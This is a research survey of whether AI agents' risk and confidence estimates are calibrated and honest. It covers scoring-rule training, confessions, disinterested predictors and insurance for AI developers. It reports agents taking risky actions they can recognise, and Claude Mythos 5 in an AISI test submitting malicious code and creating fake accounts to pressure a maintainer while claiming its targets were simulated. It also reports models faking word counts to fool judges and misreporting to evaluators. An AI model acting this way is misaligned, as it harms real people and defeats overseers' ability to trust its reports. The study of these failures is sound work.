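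The results also show that peer comparison can fail badly. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction about success on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When they reviewed finished work and looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Using a reviewer from another developer doesn't reliably fix the problem. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than other models' patches, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and every combination of reviewer and patch author was overconfident.

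### What makes self-assessments better

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, October 2026) reported a similar bias in scientific work. The agents had to find and use a published specialist model, for example to predict how RNA molecules fold. In half of the configurations, they also had to state the score they expected for their answer.

The error is the predicted score minus the actual score, divided by the gap between the specialist's score and the score the agent's own language model gets alone. On the RNA task, the specialist scores 0.735 and the language model scores zero, so an agent that predicts 0.70 and gets 0.50 has an error of 0.27. The agents were overconfident on average. They used three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5, and the smallest was more overconfident than the other two, which behaved similarly.

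Letting the agents reason before acting had almost no effect on this error. Giving them more information about the task reduced the error, especially when they got a complete recipe. Claude Sonnet 5, which Wiedmann and colleagues tested separately, was better calibrated than the largest Qwen model but scored lower on the tasks overall.

Telling agents to check their work changed little. Agents compared the answer with some reference in 19% of runs without such an instruction, and in 22% when told not to submit without convincing evidence. In about three-quarters of runs, they checked only whether the answer had the right format. But when Wiedmann and colleagues provided a tool that scored the current answer against the correct solution, checks against a reference roughly tripled and the error fell sharply. No such tool exists for a new migration, where the nearest equivalent is a sandbox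 run.

The agents also misjudged when to rely on themselves. On 152 astronomy questions, their language models alone would have scored 97%, while the specialist scored 67%. The agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and scored about 69%.

A single run is a poor test of any of these forecasts. When Wiedmann and colleagues ran each configuration five times, 42% finished in some runs but not in others. If an agent says beforehand that it has a 60% chance of finishing, one success or failure tells us little about whether that estimate was right.

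Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found only a small improvement in overall reliability. A third of that measure is a Brier score for the agents' stated confidence, and the rest covers consistency and robustness.

All these studies measured success, which is an imperfect guide to harm. A failed bug fix may hurt nobody, and a successful database migration can delete an old table that someone still needs. The agents in the programming study also failed on most tasks, so the results don't show whether an agent can distinguish a 2% risk from a 0.2% one.

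### Recognising a risk and taking it anyway

Researchers studying harm have mostly examined whether an action is dangerous, without estimating how likely the harm is. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) took 328 cases in which an agent had done something risky in a simulated environment. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asked for help, and the agent deleted files without checking whether they mattered. The researchers turned each case into three tests for nine models from 2023 to 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

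| Test | What the model had to do | Share of cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Say whether the action is risky, given a short general description | Over 98% for every model |
| Identification | Say whether the agent's run is risky, given the full log | 60% to 88% |
| Execution | Continue the task from just before the risky step, without causing risk | 5% to 26% |

Models score lower on the identification test than on the knowledge test because they fail to recognise known dangers in real cases. A model can know that deleting files without checking them is risky and still miss an instance of it in a long log. This affects anyone who asks an agent for a risk estimate, because the agent can't report a danger it hasn't noticed.

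The larger drop, between identification and execution, shows that models take actions they can recognise as risky. They may not have noticed the danger when they acted, because in the execution test they had to spot it unprompted while trying to finish a task, whereas in the identification test they were shown a log that already contained the risky action and asked about risk. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised the average pass rate across eight models from 14% to 45%, but most runs still failed.

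The test design also gives reasons not to take the percentages at face value. Every case was risky, so a model that called everything dangerous would have passed the first two tests perfectly, even though an engineer who relied on it would block every migration. The cases came from runs that had already gone wrong, so the failure rate in the execution test is higher than it would be in ordinary work. Another language model judged the agents' behaviour, and only its highest safety rating counted as a pass.

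Tang and colleagues also had a second copy of the same model review each proposed action, and it could send risky ones back. Before the review, another component rewrote the situation as a general description, like those in the knowledge test. These steps raised the average pass rate to 69%. An overseer can therefore make better use of what a model knows by asking a separate copy about an action before it runs.

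More capable models didn't have a smaller gap between identification and execution. The gap's rank correlation with the models' scores on a general ranking was −0.06. These models are now old, but a more recent incident shows a similar inconsistency.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. The testers had given the agents internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally limit hacking. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its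 maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and compared what models did during the task with what they said when asked about it directly. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. Every other model tested except Opus 5.5 showed the same mismatch.

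Mythos 5 gave inconsistent accounts of the facts, so this may not be a simple case of naming a harm and causing it anyway. During the task, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It sometimes did so even when it was told that the maintainer was real and that it should not attack them.

If an agent concludes that nobody real is affected, its honest estimate of harm to real people is zero. An overseer who asked for an estimate in the middle of the run might have received a reassuring answer, while the same model asked separately would have warned of harm. It isn't clear which answer, if either, counts as the model's belief. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder, and advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation.

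### Testing whether a stated probability is a belief

One way to test whether an agent believes the number it reports is to check whether that number explains its choices. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for a probability in one conversation and for a decision about the same case in another, then compare both with what happened. If the model believes the probability it reports, two conditions should hold.

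The report should contain everything the model knows about the outcome that affects its decision. Once the overseer knows the report, learning the decision shouldn't improve the prediction:

P(harm | report, decision) = P(harm | report).

Suppose an agent estimates a 2% chance of data loss for each of 1,000 scripts. When asked separately what to do, it would run 800 of them and hold back 200. The engineer runs all 1,000 in a sandbox and finds that 1% of the 800 lose data, compared with 6% of the 200. The estimates are perfectly calibrated, since 2% of the scripts lose data overall. But the agent appears to know more than it says, because its choices separate safer scripts from riskier ones that it gave the same estimate.

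The agent's reported risk should also guide its decision. As that risk rises, the agent should shift towards actions that are comparatively better if harm occurs, such as holding the script back. When the agent has several possible actions, the overseer looks for a value dₐ for how much better each action a is when harm occurs than when it doesn't. If qₐ(r) is the share of cases in which the agent chooses action a after reporting risk r, the sum of qₐ(r)dₐ over all actions should never fall as r rises.

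Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, the model behaves exactly as some roughly rational decision-maker with that belief might. Unlike Boutilier's charge, the test doesn't require knowing the agent's preferences.

The test complements a calibration check. An agent can stay calibrated by reporting the average risk for every script, but the test can catch it if it treats the more dangerous scripts differently when choosing what to do. An agent that halves every estimate still meets both of the test's conditions, because its reports distinguish the scripts and rise with the risk, but a calibration check would expose it given enough outcomes. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport and still pass the test.

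A failure can also be misleading if the agent cares more about some cases than others. Suppose it holds back scripts that touch payment records because mistakes there are expensive. If those scripts also fail more often than it realises, its choices will help predict data loss even though its estimates are honest. The method cannot distinguish such preferences from hidden knowledge, so it counts both as knowledge.

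Yamin and colleagues tried the test on medical diagnosis, where the model did not influence the outcome or have to predict harm from its own actions. They used GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models estimated the probability of heart disease, diabetes, fever or infant colic, and separately chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Each model assessed 200 cases per condition, with five repetitions.

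In all 16 combinations, the decisions contained information about the diagnosis that the stated probabilities did not. This extra information was usually small for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. The models had no evident reason to hide anything, so this shows incomplete reporting but not necessarily dishonesty.

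The stated probabilities guided decisions to some extent. In nine combinations, the choices clearly shifted in the right direction as the stated probability rose. The evidence was weaker in six, and in one, Llama on fever, the choices shifted the wrong way. The probabilities were also often inconsistent with one another. In a migration, for example, an agent might give an overall risk that doesn't match the average of the risks with and without a working backup, weighted by how likely the backup is to work.

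Yamin and colleagues told the models that their estimates would be judged by the Brier score. Models give different answers when asked the same question twice, so the change in their estimates has to be compared with this ordinary variation.

| Model | Typical variation when asked the same way | Typical change when told about the score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9 points | 7 points |
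| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11 points | 11 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 points | 9 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 points | 22 points |

Announcing the score made no noticeable difference for three of the four models. Llama's answers changed a lot, but the measure doesn't show whether they became more honest or more accurate. The ordinary variation in answers is a problem for an engineer with a 1% threshold, although it might be smaller for risks that close to zero.

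The prompt only described a score, and the models received no reward for doing well on it, so their lack of response doesn't show that scoring rules fail for AI agents. Training can attach a real reward to the same score.

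## Can training on scored outcomes make an agent's estimates honest?

A scoring rule can shape an agent's reports even if the agent doesn't care about the score. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the coding agent's reports of 2% score better on average than its reports of 0.9%, training will make it report 2% more often.

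*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives a short derivation for one such reward. The model gives each option a, here "harm" or "no harm", a probability pₐ, and the training program draws one option with those probabilities. The reward is cₐ − pₐ, where cₐ is 1 if the option turns out to be right and 0 otherwise. The average update to the model is then

Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ)∇ln pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½∇Σ (cₐ − pₐ)²,

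where ∇ stands for the change in the model's weights that increases a quantity fastest. The last sum is Brier's original two-sided penalty, so this reward moves the model, on average, straight towards a lower penalty. Because the update follows the average reward, it also avoids the distortion that risk aversion causes in people's reports.

However, honesty is harder to achieve through training than through payment. Friedl and colleagues point out that a payment only has to make honesty the best choice in the situation where someone pays. Training has to produce an agent that stays honest when the rewards have stopped and an engineer simply asks for an estimate. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that reinforcement learning can favour AIs with quite different motivations, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that identical behaviour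 in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. One agent may report a 2% risk because it believes that figure, and another because the scorer tends to reward it. Nobody can tell the two agents apart by their reports until the scorer makes a mistake.

### Why a pass-or-fail reward favours guessing

Developers often train models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" then gets 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average. The model's stated confidence has no effect on the reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues from theory that such training inherently produces overconfidence.

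Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the reward for a correct answer. If an answer has a probability s of being correct and the model reports q, the expected reward is

s − s(1 − s) − (q − s)² = s² − (q − s)².

The best report is q = s, and the best answer is the one most likely to be correct. The table shows the expected rewards when the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being correct.

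| What the model does | Pass-or-fail reward | Brier penalty alone | Pass-or-fail plus Brier | Pass-or-fail plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its best answer and reports 60% | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| Gives its best answer and reports 100% | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 | −∞ |
| Gives an answer it knows is wrong and reports 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the Brier penalty alone, the model scores best by giving a deliberately wrong answer, because it can be certain that the answer is wrong. The log score creates the same incentive whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for any bounded proper rule if the reward for correctness is large enough. Their formula is the no-harm bonus from Shi, Conitzer and Guo's setting, with a correct answer in place of an avoided harm.

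### What calibration training has achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so low confidence was often justified. They tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets, including mathematics and science. Their main measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

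| Model | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| The same, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points |
| Pass-or-fail plus Brier | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

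The Brier term almost eliminated the error on the trained task, with little loss of accuracy. Without that term, asking the pass-or-fail model to reason about its uncertainty only lowered its error from 37 points to 34. On new tasks, the estimates from the model trained with the Brier term were still off by 21 points on average, so they would be useless to an engineer with a 1% threshold.

Expected calibration error is a convenient summary but a poor training target. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, shows that the usual calibration errors are not proper, so a predictor with a lower error is not necessarily better or more honest. For example, an agent that always reports the average success rate has a calibration error near zero.

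This problem affects the most relevant experiment, Hathidara's *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026). Hathidara had a Qwen2.5-7B agent estimate at every step how likely its whole attempt was to succeed, and rewarded each estimate according to the final result. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, four versions of this reward cut the calibration error from 42 points to between 5 and 12. The agent succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts, as before.

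Much of the improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Failed attempts took more steps, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, much closer to 5.7%.

The agent learned to recognise difficult tasks sooner. In a check before training, its first-step estimate was 50% for all 64 tasks. After training, a first-step estimate from a successful attempt was higher than one from a failed attempt 64% to 70% of the time, up from 56%. But when Hathidara compared attempts at the *same* task, there was no detectable improvement in how well the estimates separated successes from failures. In a second environment, TextWorld, the agent got better at this in the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run. An agent trained this way might learn that migrations of old databases tend to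 go wrong, but not notice when a particular migration is going wrong.

One of the four rewards also shows how easily a sensible addition can make a rule improper. To keep the agent from always reporting 0 or 100%, it includes a bonus of 0.1 × 4q(1 − q), where q is the reported probability. The bonus is largest at 50%, so an agent that believes the probability is p does best by reporting (p + 0.2)/1.4. If it believes 2%, its best report is about 16%.

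Developers can instead leave the agent unchanged and fit a separate program to its finished runs. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, summarise each run in 48 numbers, such as the model's confidence in its words at the start and how that changed between steps. A simple linear model turns these into a probability of success. On a set of very hard exam questions, it cut the calibration error from 66 points to 3, but it ranked successes above failures only slightly better than the agent's stated confidence did (0.64 against 0.61, where 0.5 is chance). A version fitted to several other datasets had the lowest calibration error of the methods tried on GAIA, a set of tasks that require tools.

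Such a program has no stake in the task, but it may need refitting whenever the agent changes. Hathidara found that, before training, a simple measure of the model's confidence in its words predicted success better than its stated confidence did. After the model was trained on recorded runs, the same measure did worse than chance in two of three environments, because the model was most confident in its words on steps that led to failure.

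### Harms that training didn't include

None of these experiments asked for the probability of harm, and even for the probability of success, their gains on new tasks were mixed. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that teaching models calibrated confidence from examples cut their calibration error on new tasks from 47 points to 25. But the models became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with their score falling from 0.66 to 0.61. Training on examples and then using reinforcement learning gave better results on both measures than reinforcement learning alone.

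Rare harms also provide little training signal. Even under the log score, it takes about 2,000 migrations to clearly distinguish a correct estimate of 2% from a false one of 0.9%.

The developer could make losses more common in training by planting faulty scripts, but the agent would then learn the wrong base rate. If 20% of training migrations lose data and only 2% of real ones do, an agent that learned the average would report 20% for an ordinary script. Multiplying its reported odds by 0.082 corrects this, turning a report of 50% into 7.5%. The correction assumes that planted faults look like real ones. It can't help with harms that never occurred in training, such as a script that leaks records instead of deleting them.

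### When the same model also wants approval

The proof by Damani and colleagues assumes that the model's confidence doesn't affect whether its answer counts. That assumption fails under the engineer's 1% threshold, because the risk the agent reports determines whether it gets to finish. Training that rewards successful migrations and subtracts a Brier penalty would therefore reinforce the same lie that small payments fail to deter, unless the penalty counted thousands of times as much as the task reward.

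The developer sets the agent's reward for finishing a task in training and so knows it exactly, whereas the engineer can only guess what approval is worth to an operator. The developer could run every script in a sandbox and give the agent the same task reward whatever risk it reported, so the agent would gain nothing by understating the risk. This is Boutilier's idea of cancelling the private gain. It works only for the training in which the developer applies it. An agent that has learned elsewhere to get tasks finished might still understate the risk once a real engineer can block it.

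Even when the report doesn't affect approval, the two rewards can interfere because both change the same weights. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* identifies a conflict between the updates that improve accuracy and those that improve calibration. Training the two separately improved calibration without reducing the model's reasoning performance.

### Rewarding confessions separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a more complete separation of rewards. A model writes a "confession" after its main answer, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed and assesses whether it followed them. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a coding test can therefore keep the reward for passing and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

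OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure appears to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher.

This can work even if the judge doesn't know the truth, as long as honesty is the easiest way to convince it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model with a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution, so faking gets more reward. A false confession might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but an honest one should convince it more often if the model can point to the exact line where it cheated. An experiment with a weak judge fits this argument. The model learned to get away with breaking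 word limits by writing false word counts after its sentences, but its confessions to breaking the limits became more accurate, eventually approaching 100%.

If an agent skips the backup before a migration, that is easy to check, so training could reward the agent for admitting it. But no judge can check whether the agent believes the risk is 2% rather than 0.9%. Confessions are therefore better for revealing the facts behind a risk estimate than for eliciting the estimate itself. They also come after the action, whereas a warning beforehand would lead the engineer to block the action, so the agent would lose something by being candid.

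It isn't clear how much dishonesty the training removed. OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to genuine confusion. Barak and colleagues found that newer training mainly made models more likely to say they had failed an objective, when before they had often said they were unsure. Training that made reports more thorough but no more honest would produce the same result. In a test where a high score would stop the model's deployment, confessions got worse by the researchers' measure. Most of the misses were borderline cases where the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it did so to avoid a high score.

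### A predictor with no stake

Bengio and colleagues would have a separate, disinterested predictor make the estimate instead of the agent. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and nothing that happens after deployment may influence its training. Developers may not even choose between versions by how well they performed in use. The rule would allow training the predictor on an archive of past migrations, but not scoring it on migrations that went ahead because of its own estimates. New outcomes can go into the dataset for a later predictor.

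The dataset also separates facts from claims. For example, the predictor can observe that a vendor wrote "the script is safe", but it has to work out how likely the claim is to be true, along with other explanations for why the vendor wrote it. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating what people say about risk.

The safety argument concerns predictors that would let serious harm through by underestimating it. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective, and prove that

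probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most 1 in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, because the case that R and C are small rests on argument, not measurement. R should be small because a harmful plan requires many false estimates that fit together, and such a set is unlikely to arise by chance. C should be small because training never rewards the results of such a plan, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

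The argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the data or the predictor's starting assumptions to steer it towards harm. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, interactions between several predictors, or harms that a single bad estimate could cause. The migration could cause that kind of harm, because one report of 0.9% instead of 2% is enough to get the script approved. The process for separating facts from claims is so far a list of requirements, not a working program.

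A separate predictor may also know less than the agent. Barak and colleagues note that a model writing a confession can draw on everything it computed while doing the task, including reasoning it never wrote down. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the separate confidence model was slightly worse calibrated than the model that judged its own answers, on both trained and new tasks. The overseer can rely on the agent, which may know more, or on the separate predictor, which has no reason to hide what it knows, or can use both and investigate when they disagree.

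### Learning the labeller's mistakes

All these methods rely on a person or program to judge which reports were right. Friedl and colleagues prove what can happen when this evaluator is fallible. They consider an agent that answers questions with a single value, such as "safe" or "harmful", and receives a reward of 1 if the evaluator agrees.

If the evaluator is always right, the agent's expected reward equals the probability it assigns to its answer being true. It therefore does best by giving the answer it considers most probable, which the paper defines as honesty. For example, if an infallible video check is used to score a football referee's calls, the referee should follow linesmen who are right 99% of the time. The referee is honest in doing so even when the linesmen are wrong. The paper also proves that for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, the honest answers are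 exactly the true ones.

Suppose the evaluator checks a migration only by counting records, so it approves the migration even if every record is garbled. An agent that knows the records are garbled earns 1 for "safe" and 0 for "harmful". Because the evaluator's mistake is predictable, a capable agent learns to repeat it. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that fully masters the training reward is dishonest, because it reports what the evaluator will conclude. A proper scoring rule doesn't help, because the agent then scores best by estimating zero harm.

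Unpredictable mistakes do less damage than predictable ones. If the evaluator occasionally mislabels a migration at random, the true answer may still be the best one to give. Such mistakes distort probability estimates more easily, as when the unreliable audit made 3.6% the best report for a 2% risk.

The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose engineers correctly label simple code as sound or faulty, but would miss subtle faults in harder code. An agent that reports whether code is faulty gets the same rewards throughout training as one that predicts what the engineers will say. The two agents disagree only on the hard code, where the engineers most need the truth. Any training method that evaluates agents only by their training reward may therefore produce either one.

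"May" is important, because the theorem doesn't show how likely the dishonest agent is. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings or otherwise favour honest agents over equally successful dishonest ones. The result about learnable mistakes assumes that the agent's answer affects only the reward, which isn't true when a coding agent's answer decides whether its script runs.

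Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to predictors that aren't agents, including an earlier version of the disinterested predictor. That predictor partly addresses the problem by separating facts from claims. It would treat "the check found no missing records" as an observation and "no data was lost" as a hypothesis, so the overseer could ask about the hypothesis directly. This helps only if the predictor learns the difference in areas where it has seen many claims but few direct measurements. Bengio and colleagues say this assumption needs testing, and accept that a predictor might hold beliefs it can't put into words.

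## What would make an operator reveal the risk it sees?

An overseer can't retrain a company the way a developer can retrain an agent that gives false estimates, so an overseer who wants candour from an operator has to rely on fees, insurance, liability and disclosure rules. Liability, the most familiar of these, is weakest when the possible harm is greatest, because an operator can't lose more than it owns.

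### Firms that can't pay for the harm

Suppose an operator worth $5 billion believes its new system has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the operator's own expected loss is only $50 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. A safeguard that halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected damage but save the operator only $25 million. If the safeguard costs $100 million, the operator is better off without it and has a reason to hide its 1% estimate from anyone who could require the safeguard. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof: it can't pay in full for the harm it might cause, so it has too little reason to prevent it.

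Limited assets can also lead a firm to take more care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that when a firm faces bankruptcy, the money it spends on precautions would otherwise go to its victims, so the precautions are partly free to the firm. But this effect weakens as harm becomes less likely, so it does little to prevent rare catastrophes. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that judgment-proof firms take too little care, and evidence that compulsory insurance can help.

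To see which AI companies have this problem, Trout imagines a bill for $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could have paid. Many start-ups would plausibly have gone bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money, if the bill didn't scare off investors. These finances are now well out of date, and a $100 billion bill would be harder to pay.

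In papers from 2024, Trout treated judgment-proofness as the industry's main distortion, but in the 2025 analysis Trout was surprised to conclude that others matter more, including the race for market share, safety research that competitors can copy, and overconfident founders. Trout suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

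*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, because they invest the most. If that is right, a company that could pay in full for the harm it causes may still understate its risk, and may do so honestly. Even a perfect incentive for honesty would only elicit the company's overly optimistic estimate.

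### A premium as a risk estimate

An insurer makes its own estimate of the risk and loses money if that estimate is too low. Insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims, according to Trout's 2025 analysis. At 50%, an insurer that charges $30 million a year for $1 billion of cover expects to pay $15 million a year in claims. That could reflect a 1.5% annual chance of a full $1 billion loss or a 15% annual chance of a $100 million loss. Like shares in the overseer's project, a premium indicates an expected cost but not the probability of any particular harm.

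Insurance also reduces the judgment-proof problem, because the operator pays before any harm occurs. If the operator worth $5 billion had to insure the whole $100 billion, far more than insurers would offer, it would pay at least $1 billion a year for a 1% annual risk. Halving the risk would save it $500 million a year, more than the $100 million safeguard costs. An operator that can't pay for the damage has no reason to buy such cover voluntarily, which is why Trout wants to make it compulsory.

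The operator now has a reason to understate its risk to the insurer, but it may also have a reason to disclose evidence. Suppose three operators have annual risks of 1%, 2% and 3% of causing a $1 billion loss. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges each $20 million, ignoring its own costs. The safest operator can cut its premium to $10 million by sharing convincing test results. The insurer then has to charge the other two $25 million each, so the operator with a 2% risk saves $5 million by sharing its results too. The riskiest operator gains nothing by sharing, but the insurer can infer its risk from the missing results and charge it $30 million. This stops working if test results are easy to fake, or if sharing them would reveal trade secrets or invite lawsuits.

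Nuclear insurers thoroughly check what operators tell them. When the US government began licensing commercial nuclear plants, utilities largely refused to build them without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 led insurers to pool their money in what became American Nuclear Insurers. The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants, and raises premiums for those that do badly. Trout reports that the pool's ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with an industry safety index that is usually private.

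The industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, can also put pressure on operators. Trout's 2024 paper on liability describes a utility that ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took its concerns to the utility's board and the regulator, and got the chief executive and chief operating officer fired.

Nuclear insurance premiums were also good risk estimates. A 1981 study inferred from them that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, whereas the latest official report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. If the insurers' figure was right, gathering fairly strong evidence against the official one would take about 410 reactor-years on average, according to the log-score calculation used earlier for rare harms. A fleet of 70 reactors would take about six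 years, but the insurers had to set their prices before that evidence existed.

Part of the gap may have reflected a margin for uncertainty rather than better knowledge. Insurers also don't bear the worst losses, because their policies have limits. American Nuclear Insurers has not substantially raised its maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, since 1957. A reactor also changes little between inspections, while an AI developer may replace its model within months.

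Terrorism insurance shows what happens when insurers haven't thought of a risk. Before September 11, 2001, US insurers typically included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra cost. The attacks, which governments and markets hadn't foreseen either, cost them $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold, though the danger had surely not grown that much. Trout concludes that insurers price known risks fairly well, even with little data, but fail badly on risks they haven't imagined.

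Insurers are thinking about AI catastrophes, but few want to cover them. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at about 6% to 10% of the insured amount per year, and that the market would probably fail well before cover reached $2 billion. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05% to 0.5%. If half the premium paid for claims, a price of 6% to 10% would imply a 3% to 5% annual chance of a full loss, but much of that price would be a charge for uncertainty. Premiums can also understate the risk, because insurers sometimes underprice a new kind of cover to win customers and collect data.

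Trout would therefore require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, and would not let them buy it from their own subsidiaries. Ideally, the developers would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. With five equal members, a $2 billion claim against one would cost each of them $400 million, so every member would want to know what the others were hiding. Developers could also lend the mutual some engineers who understand the systems. But the members compete with one another and may not want a rival's engineer looking at their models.

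Investors could also put a price on the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* discusses catastrophe bonds, which pay a high yield but absorb losses if a predefined disaster occurs. If investors would lose their entire investment in a disaster and demand a yield four percentage points above that of a safe bond, they are treating the annual chance of disaster as about 4%, or less if they also want compensation for taking the risk. Investors pay upfront, so nobody has to collect the money after a disaster. But investors such as hedge funds know even less than insurers about what a developer has seen in its own tests.

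### Costing disasters that haven't happened

A government can at least make insurers estimate their losses from a disaster before it happens. Since 2016 the US Treasury has run an annual "data call" for terrorism insurance, in which it describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers how much the attack would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, over 90% respond, and the whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes the same exercise for AI catastrophes.

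The theory behind the proposal comes from *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that the main obstacle to analysing catastrophic AI risk is that nobody can list the possible catastrophes, partly because people infer future risks only from past ones. Writing scenarios extends the list, and asking underwriters to cost those scenarios adds discipline. In Trout's terms, this moves risks from the group that insurers price badly to the group they price fairly well.

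The data call collects insurers' estimates of how much an attack would cost, but not how likely it is. One scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, had estimated losses of more than $240 billion. If such an attack has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year, the expected annual cost is about $240 million. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it is about $2.4 million. The loss estimate is the same in both cases. AI developers might know more about the probability, but the data call goes to insurers instead. The Treasury also receives the answers in aggregated, anonymous form, so it couldn't reward the more accurate insurers even if the attack took place.

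### A fee set by survey

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a way to estimate the missing probability and to charge developers for disasters that no private insurer would cover. The scheme has five steps:

1. A government agency describes possible AI disasters and puts a cost on each.
2. At regular intervals, perhaps every year, it asks experts how likely each disaster is within a given time for an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. The experts include the developers, but independent ones make up the vast majority.
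3. It pays the experts using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.
4. It turns the answers into a scale of fees that rises with computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, and fixes the scale until the next survey.
5. Any developer that wants to train a model above a certain size must have taken part in the last survey and must pay the fee for each training run. In return, the government covers its liability for the disasters.

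The data call could supply the costs needed for the first step. The fees would help fund safety research, and the government would add more money to projects that attract many contributors. Under the standard matching formula, a project receives $16 million if four developers each give $1 million, but only $4 million if one developer gives $4 million.

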